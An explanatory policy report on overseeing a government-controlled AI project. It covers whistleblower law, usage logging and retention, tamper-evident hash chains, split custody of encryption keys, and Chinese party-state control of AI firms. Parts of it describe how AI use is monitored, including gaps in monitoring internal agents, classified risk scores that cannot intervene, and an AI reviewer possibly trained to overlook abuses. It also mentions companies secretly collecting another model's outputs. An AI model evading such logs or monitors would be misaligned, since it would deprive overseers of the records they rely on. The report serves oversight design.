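It is also a crime for federal employees to strike, punishable by up to a year and a day in prison. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who had walked out. The ban doesn't cover employees of private contractors, which run most national laboratories, so whether it applied to a state project would depend on the project's legal form. Employees could legally quit in either case, but if the government had merged the leading companies, they would have no comparable American employer to move to. The 2023 letter in which OpenAI employees threatened to quit would have had much less force without Microsoft's offer of jobs.

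### What government staff gain

Government employees have protections that most American workers lack. A private company can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, but most established civil servants can lose their jobs only for a stated cause, and they can appeal. They can also report wrongdoing through official channels, including inspectors general and members of Congress.

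The difference is greatest for the abuses that concentrated power would involve. The table compares California's SB 53, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (a bipartisan bill proposed in Congress in 2025), and existing law for federal employees.

| | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | Federal employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Staff who deal with critical safety risks | Employees and independent contractors | Most civil servants, with separate rules for intelligence agencies |
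| What danger counts | A single incident that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | A "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Abuse of authority | Only if it breaks a law | Only if it breaks a law or creates such a danger | Yes |
| Outsiders they can tell | California's attorney general and federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress | Inspectors general, Congress and, if the information isn't secret, the public |

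Suppose an engineer learns that officials are using a model to compile lists of political opponents, and no court has yet ruled the practice illegal. If the engineer works for a company, SB 53 wouldn't protect them for reporting the lists as a danger, since the lists don't threaten 50 lives. California's general whistleblower law would protect them only if they reasonably believed the lists broke a law. A civil servant could report the same lists as an abuse of authority without identifying a law they broke.

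The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has useful protections for employees who report concerns inside a company. It requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This burden of proof is important because companies nearly always give another reason for the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

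The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, and that the law doesn't clearly protect someone who warns the public, even in an emergency. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, but contractors have no protection because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly. SB 53's exception for federal contracts might also let a classified agreement override the right to contact the state's attorney general.

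The federal proposal would fill some of these gaps. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025, and two of them offered a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. The proposal's text protects a "lawful act" of disclosure, which probably excludes an engineer who gives secrets to a regulator who isn't cleared to receive them. A separate law already protects defence contractors' employees who report contract-related abuses to Congress or an inspector general, but it doesn't apply to intelligence agencies.

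Intelligence staff have to follow a narrower route. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told the committees that the complaint existed, and the White House released it within weeks. The House impeached Trump over the matter, and Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

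The channel worked in that case, but only because Atkinson was willing to risk his job. Recent changes have made people in his position easier to replace. Trump dismissed inspectors general en masse in January 2025, and two weeks later he dismissed the head of the office that investigates retaliation against civil servants. In February 2026 his administration completed a rule that could remove the usual appeal rights from an estimated 50,000 federal jobs that influence policy. Senior staff of a government AI project might well hold such jobs. They would have stronger formal protection than Google's employees, but that protection would depend on officials whom the president could dismiss.

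### When AI does the research

Employees have leverage only if the people in charge need them. Dario Amodei said in October 2025 that Claude was writing about 90 per cent of the code on many of Anthropic's teams. In October 2026 Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, although about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The second figure matters more for leverage, because a company can't carry on for long without its engineers if people still have a hand in seven out of eight changes. Amodei has also argued that engineers become more productive when AI writes their code, so a company may want just as many of them. The people who choose which experiments to run may even gain power for a while, since each of them directs more work.

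Employees would have less leverage if AI could choose the experiments too. Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience might then stop working, because leaders could replace the strikers with AI. A chief executive facing a letter like the one OpenAI's employees signed could let most of the signatories go and keep training the next model. A government could do the same, and could develop weapons without human researchers who might tell anyone. Changing who controls the project wouldn't restore the leverage. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already making it harder to organise, because companies were employing fewer people.

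Even if automation left a laboratory without the hundreds of employees needed for a strike, one person could still disclose what it was doing. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working for the National Security Agency, revealed that it was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. An appeals court later ruled the programme unlawful, and Congress ended it in 2015. The people who still had access at an automated laboratory might each see more of the project than an engineer does now.

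The number of witnesses still matters. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 87 per cent with 100 witnesses, but about 18 per cent with ten. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the chance would probably fall further than this calculation shows, because a leader planning something illegal would choose the ten most loyal people.

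Automation weakens strikes sooner than it weakens whistleblowing. Legislators could slow the decline of whistleblowing by requiring that several people who don't owe their jobs to the same leader have access to the strongest models, and by giving them someone with a security clearance to report concerns to. These measures would be useful in a company and essential in a secret government project, where an employee who goes to the press instead may go to prison.

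## Usage records in commercial and classified systems

Usage records can expose abuse even if every witness stays silent, which is one reason Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to log how people use their models. But these logs protect the public only if someone outside the abuser's control can read them.

Suppose an official pastes the names and social media posts of 500 people into an AI model and asks it to rank them by hostility to the president. What happens to that prompt depends on which system the official uses.

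| Setting | What the system records | Who holds the record | For how long | Who can read it | Who can compel disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Prompt and answer, linked to an account | The AI company | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | The user, and some company staff in limited cases | Courts, and police with a warrant |
| Business account with no retention | Safety scores and account changes, but usually no text | The AI company | Up to two years if software flags the content | A few company reviewers | Courts, though there is little to disclose |
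| Government cloud | Often nothing, unless the agency turns logging on | The agency | The agency decides, within federal records rules | People the agency authorises | Inspectors general, Congress and courts |
| Classified deployment | Risk scores, and whatever else the agency logs | The agency or its contractors | Not public | Cleared people with a need to know | Cleared inspectors general and committees, and occasionally courts |

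### A public service

When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to save all the output it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered most versions of ChatGPT and most customers of its API, the interface through which businesses connect their own software to a model. It didn't cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses for which OpenAI had agreed to store nothing.

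The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new conversations as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep what it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also continue saving output from accounts linked to a list of websites named by the publishers. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the saved data.

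The publishers later obtained other logs. In January 2026 a judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from the tens of billions it keeps, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

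A court can therefore make an AI company preserve and hand over an enormous number of private conversations. Someone on the official's list could ask for far fewer, but would have to act within about a month of the official deleting the chat. They are unlikely to do so if they don't know the list exists.

### A business account with no retention

OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete API prompts and answers within 30 days. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the AI company keeps neither after the model replies. Wang's order had no effect on these customers because OpenAI had no records of theirs to save.

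Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that score conversations for signs of misuse. It may keep the text of flagged conversations for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps a separate log of administrative changes to users, access keys and settings, described in OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. An investigator could learn from this log that the official's office had created a new key, but not what anyone typed.

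In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero retention for its strongest models, and it now requires 30 days' retention for them. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping that one will work. By default no Anthropic staff can read the stored text, and whenever an approved reviewer does, the system records it in a log that the reviewer can't change.

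Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses objected to the 30-day rule, so Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop an alternative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer stores the logs in its own cloud account and can hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs for serious misuse and sends its warnings to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, but OpenAI also learns the category and severity of each warning and can decide whether to act on it.

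Both systems protect a customer's secrets from the AI company better than they protect the public from the customer. If the official's own office is the customer, Anthropic's warning goes to that office, while OpenAI would at least know that something had happened. The systems may not give any warning about a ranked list of critics, because Anthropic's announcement mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords but not this kind of use.

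### A government cloud

Many agencies use AI models through a cloud company. Amazon's Bedrock service lets a customer log every prompt and answer, along with the role of the account that sent the prompt, but this logging is off by default. If an agency turns it on, neither AWS, Amazon's cloud business, nor the model's developer can see the logs. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models also applies on Bedrock, but the stored text stays with AWS.

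The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other federal agencies, has been trying to make this separation a standard contract term. Its March 2026 draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, counted prompts, answers, metadata and logs as government data. A revised version in June would give the government ownership of all such data and restrict the vendor's access to it, according to PubKGroup. Agencies have good reasons to want this, since their prompts may contain tax or medical records, but the vendor then can't check whether an agency is following the vendor's rules.

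Federal records law requires agencies to keep only some of the material that their use of AI generates. In August 2026 the National Archives advised agencies that using AI "does not, in and of itself" create a federal record (quoted in Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). According to the National Archives, a prompt is likely to be a record if an agency system saves it and staff circulate it or use it for official purposes, and so is an audit trail that an agency uses in an investigation. Agencies may destroy AI-related records only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved (National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*). But FedScoop reports that agencies needn't keep material that staff use for "personal convenience", such as query results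 that staff never act on.

If the official saves the ranking and emails it to colleagues, the agency should keep both the prompt and the ranking, but it may have nothing to keep if the official only reads the ranking on a screen, remembers the top ten names and closes the window.

### A classified deployment

In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an order in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War that describes what the company could see of classified use. The government didn't contest these facts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a more limited safeguard that gives prompts a risk score. According to the order, Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't intervene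 or change how the model behaves. Anthropic also can't read the department's prompts, so it couldn't directly see whether the military kept to the "purely contractual limit" on mass surveillance of Americans.

The official's request might therefore get a very high score without anyone at Anthropic finding out. The company could learn of a breach of its contract only if the department, a contractor or a journalist told it.

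OpenAI claims to have a much better view of how its models are used. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs only in the cloud, behind filters and classifiers that OpenAI operates and updates. OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside the department. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the department respects the company's limits, and that it could end the contract over a violation.

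By that description, a classifier could flag the official's prompt and a cleared OpenAI employee could investigate. OpenAI's description omits who stores the logs, how long they are kept and whom the employee may tell. The agreement does not cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency. These agencies would need a new contract, and they are the part of the department most likely to handle Americans' communications in bulk.

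Google appears to have accepted less. It agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The contract denies it "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. A company with no veto could still keep records, but Google's protesting employees doubted that it could monitor classified use. They cited the isolated networks and a Pentagon policy that forbids outsiders from imposing controls on the department's AI systems, according to an AFP report carried by Space War.

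### Who inside the state can read the records

The agency's own managers and security staff see its logs first. They may also be the people who ordered the misuse.

The agency's inspector general has a legal right to almost all of its records. In the Department of War, however, the secretary can halt an inspector general's inquiry into intelligence or sensitive operational plans by deciding that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress.

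Members of Congress don't need security clearances, and the law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But a civilian department that used a chatbot to rank its critics might not consider this an intelligence activity. The committees would then have to learn about the usage log from someone else before they could demand it.

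The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of federal judges chosen by the chief justice, oversees surveillance under FISA and can demand detailed reports about it. But the court has no role if the official's 500 names and posts came from public websites or a data broker. The archivists decide when agencies may destroy records but seldom examine how officials used them. They also aren't independent of the president, who can dismiss the head of the National Archives, as Trump did in February 2025.

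### Audits of FBI searches

The surveillance court's records contain the best evidence that government logs can expose misuse. Section 702 of FISA, the law that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* challenged, lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies. Foreigners often write to Americans, so the collection includes many Americans' messages. The FBI can search the collection using an American's name or email address if the search is likely to produce foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

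In an opinion released in May 2023, the court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches over several years. One analyst had searched for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department's reviewers found that only eight of them had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities. FBI staff had also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests of mid-2020. A later opinion described an October 2022 search for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a local police chief.

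The FBI then changed its software so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data, which some systems had previously searched by default. Staff also needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. By the government's count, searches for Americans fell from about three million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 57,000 the year after. The FBI's internal auditors found that 82 per cent of sampled searches followed the rules before the changes and 96 per cent did afterwards. At a 4 per cent failure rate, nearly 4,800 of 119,000 searches would still be improper.

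These audits needed much more than a log. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to record each search term it used to look for an American. The FBI argued that it didn't have to mark which terms concerned Americans, and complied only after losing in two surveillance courts. Justice Department lawyers from outside the FBI visited its offices, sampled the searches and asked staff to justify them. They reported violations to a court that had to approve the programme's rules every year. Congress also had to renew the law periodically, which gave the FBI a strong reason to show improvement.

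The process was slow, however. Americans didn't learn about searches from 2020 until 2023. The process also relied on executive branch employees, and the FBI's director reportedly closed the bureau's internal auditing office in 2025.

In 2024, Justice Department reviewers learned that FBI staff had been using a filter to find particular people's messages, and that the software didn't log this as a search. This problem could be much worse with AI. Under the FBI's rules, looking up 500 people takes 500 searches, but the official in the example used one prompt. An AI agent told to "find troublemakers" could read a whole database without anyone typing a name, so a useful log would have to record which files the model opened as well as what the user asked.

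### Use inside the AI companies

The retention policies above cover use by customers. When employees use a model before its release, the company alone decides what to record. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents.

Anthropic's log of reviewers who open customers' conversations shows that a company can monitor its own staff in ways they can't easily evade. The same method could cover a chief executive's use of an unreleased model, but only if the chief executive couldn't switch the log off and someone else, such as a board committee, received it directly. Directors are in a good position to demand this while a company leads the project. If the state took over, an inspector general would need the same access from the first day, because records from the handover would show who had obtained unusual privileges.

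### Making a log hard to alter

Whoever runs a log can usually edit it. Edits are still possible in a tamper-evident log, but they are easy to detect because a hash links each entry to everything before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text.

In a toy version, the system starts with a fingerprint of 10 and gives each entry a number. To calculate an entry's fingerprint, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits.

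1. An analyst summarises a report, which the system turns into the number 12. The calculation is 10 × 7 + 12 = 82, so the fingerprint is 82.
2. The official ranks 500 critics, which becomes 45. The calculation is 82 × 7 + 45 = 619, so the fingerprint is 19.
3. Another analyst translates a letter, which becomes 30. The calculation is 19 × 7 + 30 = 163, so the fingerprint is 63.

That evening the system sends the number 63 to a judge, who can't learn anything about the entries from it.

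A month later, the official changes the second entry to "ranks 500 suppliers", which changes the entry's number to 28. The second fingerprint is now 02, because 82 × 7 + 28 = 602. The third fingerprint is calculated from the second, so it changes too, to 2 × 7 + 30 = 44. If the official deleted the second entry instead, the last fingerprint would be 04, because 82 × 7 + 30 = 604. Either way, the log no longer ends in 63. The official can recalculate every fingerprint in the agency's copy, but can't change the number that the judge holds.

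With only 100 possible fingerprints, the official could cheat by also altering the third entry until the log ended in 63 again. Real systems calculate the hash from the full text of each entry. The common standard SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two texts that have the same hash.

A hash chain can't reveal a prompt that never entered the log, so the software should not run the model until outside servers confirm that they have received the new fingerprint. Similarly, since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has trusted new website security certificates only if their issuers have entered them in public tamper-evident logs run by several organisations.

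Auditors can also compare the log with the servers' workload, which AI companies measure in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a month's log accounts for 40 million tokens but the servers processed 60 million, 20 million tokens of use went unlogged. The General Services Administration's March draft left bare token counts out of its definition of government data, so a vendor running the servers could keep them. On a classified network that the agency runs itself, a cleared auditor would have to check the token count.

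### Custody shared between several bodies

A usage log needs protection from destruction and snooping. Several bodies can each hold an encrypted copy, which makes the log hard to destroy, and the key can be divided between them so that none can read the log alone.

Suppose the key is the number 5 and any two of three bodies should be able to recover it. The system draws a line on a graph that starts at a height of 5 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. Each body receives a different point on the line, with heights of 8 after one step, 11 after two and 14 after three. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so a single body learns nothing about the key. Any two bodies can draw the line through their points and follow it back to its starting height of 5. Real systems use very large numbers and can require a different number of bodies to recover the key.

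Who holds the shares matters more than how many there are. Suppose opening a log takes three of five shares. If the agency, its inspector general and the attorney general each hold one, a president who controls all three can open the log, and the other two holders can't open it without one of them. If the agency and its inspector general hold two shares, and the surveillance court and one committee from each chamber of Congress hold the other three, the president can't open the log alone or stop the others from opening it. This protection is much weaker if the president's allies lead both committees.

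### Secrecy, privacy and volume

Security officials would object that a log of classified prompts reveals what a government knows and fears, and that every extra copy gives foreign spies another target. Sending out fingerprints instead of text addresses much of this objection, since a stolen fingerprint is useless to a spy. Encrypted copies are riskier, and for the most sensitive programmes it may be wiser to keep every copy on classified networks, in systems controlled by different bodies. The Section 702 audits show that cleared outsiders can inspect secret searches for years without ending the programme.

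Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because logs meant to expose surveillance could also be used to conduct it. OpenAI complained that Wang's order forced it to keep conversations that people had chosen to delete. A government looking for critics would find a chatbot company's logs far more useful than a list of donors.

Officials who use a model in their jobs are exercising public power, so the government should keep their prompts for years. Ordinary people's chats should be deleted quickly unless there is a specific reason to keep them. This division doesn't fully protect privacy, because an official's prompt may contain private information about 500 other people. Reviewers could see the request and the number of people involved, but not their names unless a judge agreed to reveal them.

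Usage records are easier to store than to review. If an agency sends a million prompts a day and each exchange takes up 20 kilobytes, a year's text comes to about 7.3 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, but nobody could read it all. A team that reads 1,000 randomly chosen prompts a day has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing any particular one. If an official sends a separate prompt for each of 500 critics in one day, the team has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them.

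Random sampling therefore works well for finding repeated abuses but is likely to miss a single large one. Reviewers could look first at prompts that involve many named people, as under the FBI's rule on large batches. They could also have an AI model read everything, but it shouldn't be the agency's own, in case someone has trained it to overlook what the agency's leaders do.

### Records after a return

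If a government took over a frontier company and later sold it, both sets of records would probably go to the wrong party. The new owners would need the log of what officials had done with the model, but it would be government property, and much of it might stay classified for 25 years or more. If the project also kept the commercial practice of deleting prompts after 30 days, only the last month of prompts would remain from a two-year takeover.

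A law authorising the takeover could suspend the deletion of records of officials' use, send sealed copies to the National Archives, and clear a few of the new directors, or an auditor they choose, to read them. It could also require the project to send fingerprints of the log to a court throughout the takeover. The new directors could then check whether anyone had altered the log, even if they had to wait years for permission to read some of it.

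If the government took over OpenAI, it would acquire every chat that users hadn't deleted, some of them years old, and it might keep copies even after selling the company. The law could order officials to destroy those copies, but the company and its users would have no reliable way to check that they had. A hash chain wouldn't help, because it can reveal changes to a log but not copying. The safest course is for the company to hold as few of the public's conversations as possible before any takeover begins.

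## Party-state control of AI firms in China

In China, the Communist Party supervises the AI companies, the agencies that regulate them and the judges who would hear their complaints. An American AI company, by contrast, can sue the government that punishes it, as Anthropic did, and a judge can sometimes make officials show their records. The leading Chinese developers still have private owners, so they are the best existing example of state-directed AI. The Cairo Review calls the arrangement "state steering" and argues that Beijing rarely needs to seize a company because it has many milder ways to direct one.

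### Party committees

The party's constitution requires any organisation with three or more party members to form a party unit, and under company law, companies must provide the conditions for the unit's work. By the party's own count, 73 per cent of private companies had a unit at the end of 2017. According to Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders, the governance code for listed companies also requires them to have party organisations.

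In many private companies, the party unit mostly runs study sessions and volunteer events. It can't overrule the board unless the company's charter lets it. But its secretary is often a senior manager, who can tell colleagues what officials want before anyone issues an order.

In April 2018 regulators told ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to close a popular joke app that they considered vulgar. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised the next day. He promised to strengthen party work in the company and to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance's party secretary was already in charge of its content as editor-in-chief.

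### One per cent shares

A special management share is a small holding, often 1 per cent, that a state-backed investor buys in a company's Chinese subsidiary. It usually comes with a board seat, so it works much like an American golden share.

In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund that the internet regulator had helped set up, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary for 2 million yuan (about $300,000). The new shareholder appointed an official, Wu Shugang, as one of the subsidiary's three directors. According to press reports, the subsidiary's articles also gave this director a say in investment plans and senior appointments. ByteDance says the holding concerns only its Chinese services, which needed it for a news licence. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2023 that another state-backed investor had bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba media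 subsidiary in Guangzhou.

As one of three directors, Wu couldn't win a vote alone, but could read the board's papers and tell the other two what the regulator thought. The regulator could withdraw the licences the business depended on.

### The intelligence law and model registration

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Intelligence agencies can ask a company for help, and anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention or a criminal charge. The law also requires agencies to respect people's rights, and lawyers hired by the telecoms company Huawei argued that it doesn't oblige companies to install backdoors. But the law has no procedure for contesting a request in court.

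Because the requests are secret, there is no good public example of one made to an AI company. The US Supreme Court mentioned the duty to cooperate when it upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, though American officials had not publicly shown that China had used that duty to take TikTok users' data.

Since August 2023, companies have had to register most generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public. A developer tests its model and submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers should keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it isn't supposed to answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a separate set of acceptable questions about subjects such as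 Chinese politics and history. ByteDance and Zhipu, a Beijing developer, were in the first group to win approval, on 31 August 2023.

These rules restrain companies far more than officials. They don't cover models that a company or research institute uses only internally, and the tests don't check whether an agency might use a model to find its critics.

The regulator can also intervene after approving a service. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly sending their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, reports that the regulator summoned all seven and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. It wanted to know whether sensitive user data had reached Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.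 Alibaba had sent more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million requests, but the investigation didn't focus on it. The regulator had announced no penalty by late September. It can withdraw a product without a court order, so it is a stronger check on these companies' executives than anything in the American state laws.

### State money

State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital that one data company tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. The money passes through national funds, city investment companies, state-owned firms and privately managed funds, which can make the state's total holding in a company hard to see (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*).

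Unusually, DeepSeek took no outside investment for its first few years, but it raised money in two rounds in 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control after the first round by leading it himself, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The second round, of nearly $16 billion, brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*).

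Company records show that each holding is small. The second-round investors hold their shares through a platform that owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and an entity under the state-controlled Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7 per cent of the platform's money, which gives each about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek. Neither could outvote Liang. The state probably has more influence through DeepSeek's need for computing power, licences and another round of funding.

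State money can also give a company bargaining power. In March 2025 Zhipu took 1 billion yuan from investors backed by Hangzhou, 500 million from a state-owned group in Zhuhai and 300 million from a state fund in Chengdu. All three cities wanted AI jobs and prestige, and Zhipu could offer each a local presence.

### Travel and foreign deals

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned companies. In 2026 it extended these controls to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, who now need approval before going abroad. State Council rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warned that officials can define such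 offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short holidays. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) explains that the list of people affected will probably grow, though the policy requires permission rather than banning all travel. The policy may harm Beijing's interests. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg report, suggests that ambitious researchers may leave early in their careers, before anyone puts them on the list.

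The controls can also reach companies that have left China. Manus, a start-up whose AI agents browse the web and write reports, closed its Chinese offices in 2025 and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

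Manus announced in August 2026 that it was becoming independent again. As part of the change, it told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since Meta bought it, more than seven months of records, and gave them until 23 August to make copies (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

### Five companies in 2026

| Company | Private control | Known state link | Event in 2026 |
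|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Listed in New York and Hong Kong, with a group of senior managers nominating most directors | 1 per cent of a media subsidiary | Leading AI staff need approval to travel |
| ByteDance | Founder, staff and mostly foreign investors | 1 per cent of its main Chinese subsidiary and a board seat | Moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture and kept just under 20 per cent |
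| DeepSeek | Its founder | Small holdings by China Mobile, China Telecom and others | Regulator questioned its staff over user data |
| Moonshot | Founders and investors that include Alibaba | Model registration and data rules | Regulator questioned its staff over user data |
| Zhipu | Listed in Hong Kong since January | Investment from several city governments | Regulator summoned it over Anthropic's allegations |

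The state isn't publicly known to hold a majority stake in any of these firms. Its known special management shares are in media businesses, so its other means of control matter more for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American labs openly supply the Pentagon. But a US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. The military may not need DeepSeek's help, because it can download the company's open-weight models and run them itself.

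### How much ownership matters

In 2015 the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to who controls a large Chinese company. Managers of state-owned companies often ignore the state, while owners of private ones need political connections to get loans, licences and protection. Milhaupt and Zheng found that 95 of the 100 largest private companies had a founder or controller who was, or had been, a member of a party or state body such as a people's congress.

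In their work on "party-state capitalism", Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that under Xi Jinping the party has come to put political security ahead of growth. They argue that it uses party units, state investment and discipline of business leaders to bring private companies into line.

*Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) is the best test of these ideas. It uses a campaign that began in 2015, when the party told state-owned companies to write its role into their charters. The government later published model clauses. Private companies did not have to adopt them, so any that did acted voluntarily, at least formally.

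Lin and Milhaupt searched the filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2018. They then read the charters by hand and recorded which of ten model clauses each company had adopted. They found that 1,046 companies had changed their charters. About a tenth of the state-owned companies had not made changes, despite the instruction, while nearly 6 per cent of the private companies had.

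Most private companies chose the mild clauses.

| Clause | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the party's constitution | 99% | 97% |
| Board consults the party committee before major decisions | 74% | 37% |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 66% | 23% |
| Chairman is also party secretary | 34% | 5% |

The percentages in the table cover only companies that changed their charters. Boards had to consult the party at 37 per cent of private adopters, which is 53 companies, or about 2 per cent of all the private companies in the study. Private companies with politically connected directors or chief executives were more likely to adopt clauses. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that private companies mainly used them to signal loyalty without giving the party a formal role in decisions.

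Shareholders sometimes resisted charter changes, which need two-thirds of the votes. In January 2017, the state-owned Tianjin Real Estate Development failed to get enough votes for its change. The government agency in charge of state-owned companies then paused such votes at companies where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. Tianjin Real Estate tried again in May, and the change passed almost unanimously.

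Chen and Lin (2021) also found that managers often didn't want party interference, particularly at companies registered outside China. Companies that adopted party clauses mostly accepted some party involvement in organisation or management but gave up less control over personnel.

Neither study shows how much influence the party actually has. A company whose charter doesn't mention the party can still obey a regulator's phone call, and the party committee at a company with all ten clauses may do little. Lin and Milhaupt's data also stop a year before December 2019, when the party first called on private companies to set up committees and carry out party building themselves. The sample didn't include Alibaba, which was listed elsewhere, or ByteDance, which wasn't listed.

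Other research suggests that companies also influence the state. Using registration records for all Chinese companies, Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh, Zheng Song and Xin Wang found that the number of private owners with a direct stake in a joint venture with the state almost tripled between 2000 and 2019. They link the increase to local officials who offer favoured owners special deals, such as land or permits, in return for investment. AI companies have also had some influence on the central government. The April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required only effective steps to improve its accuracy.

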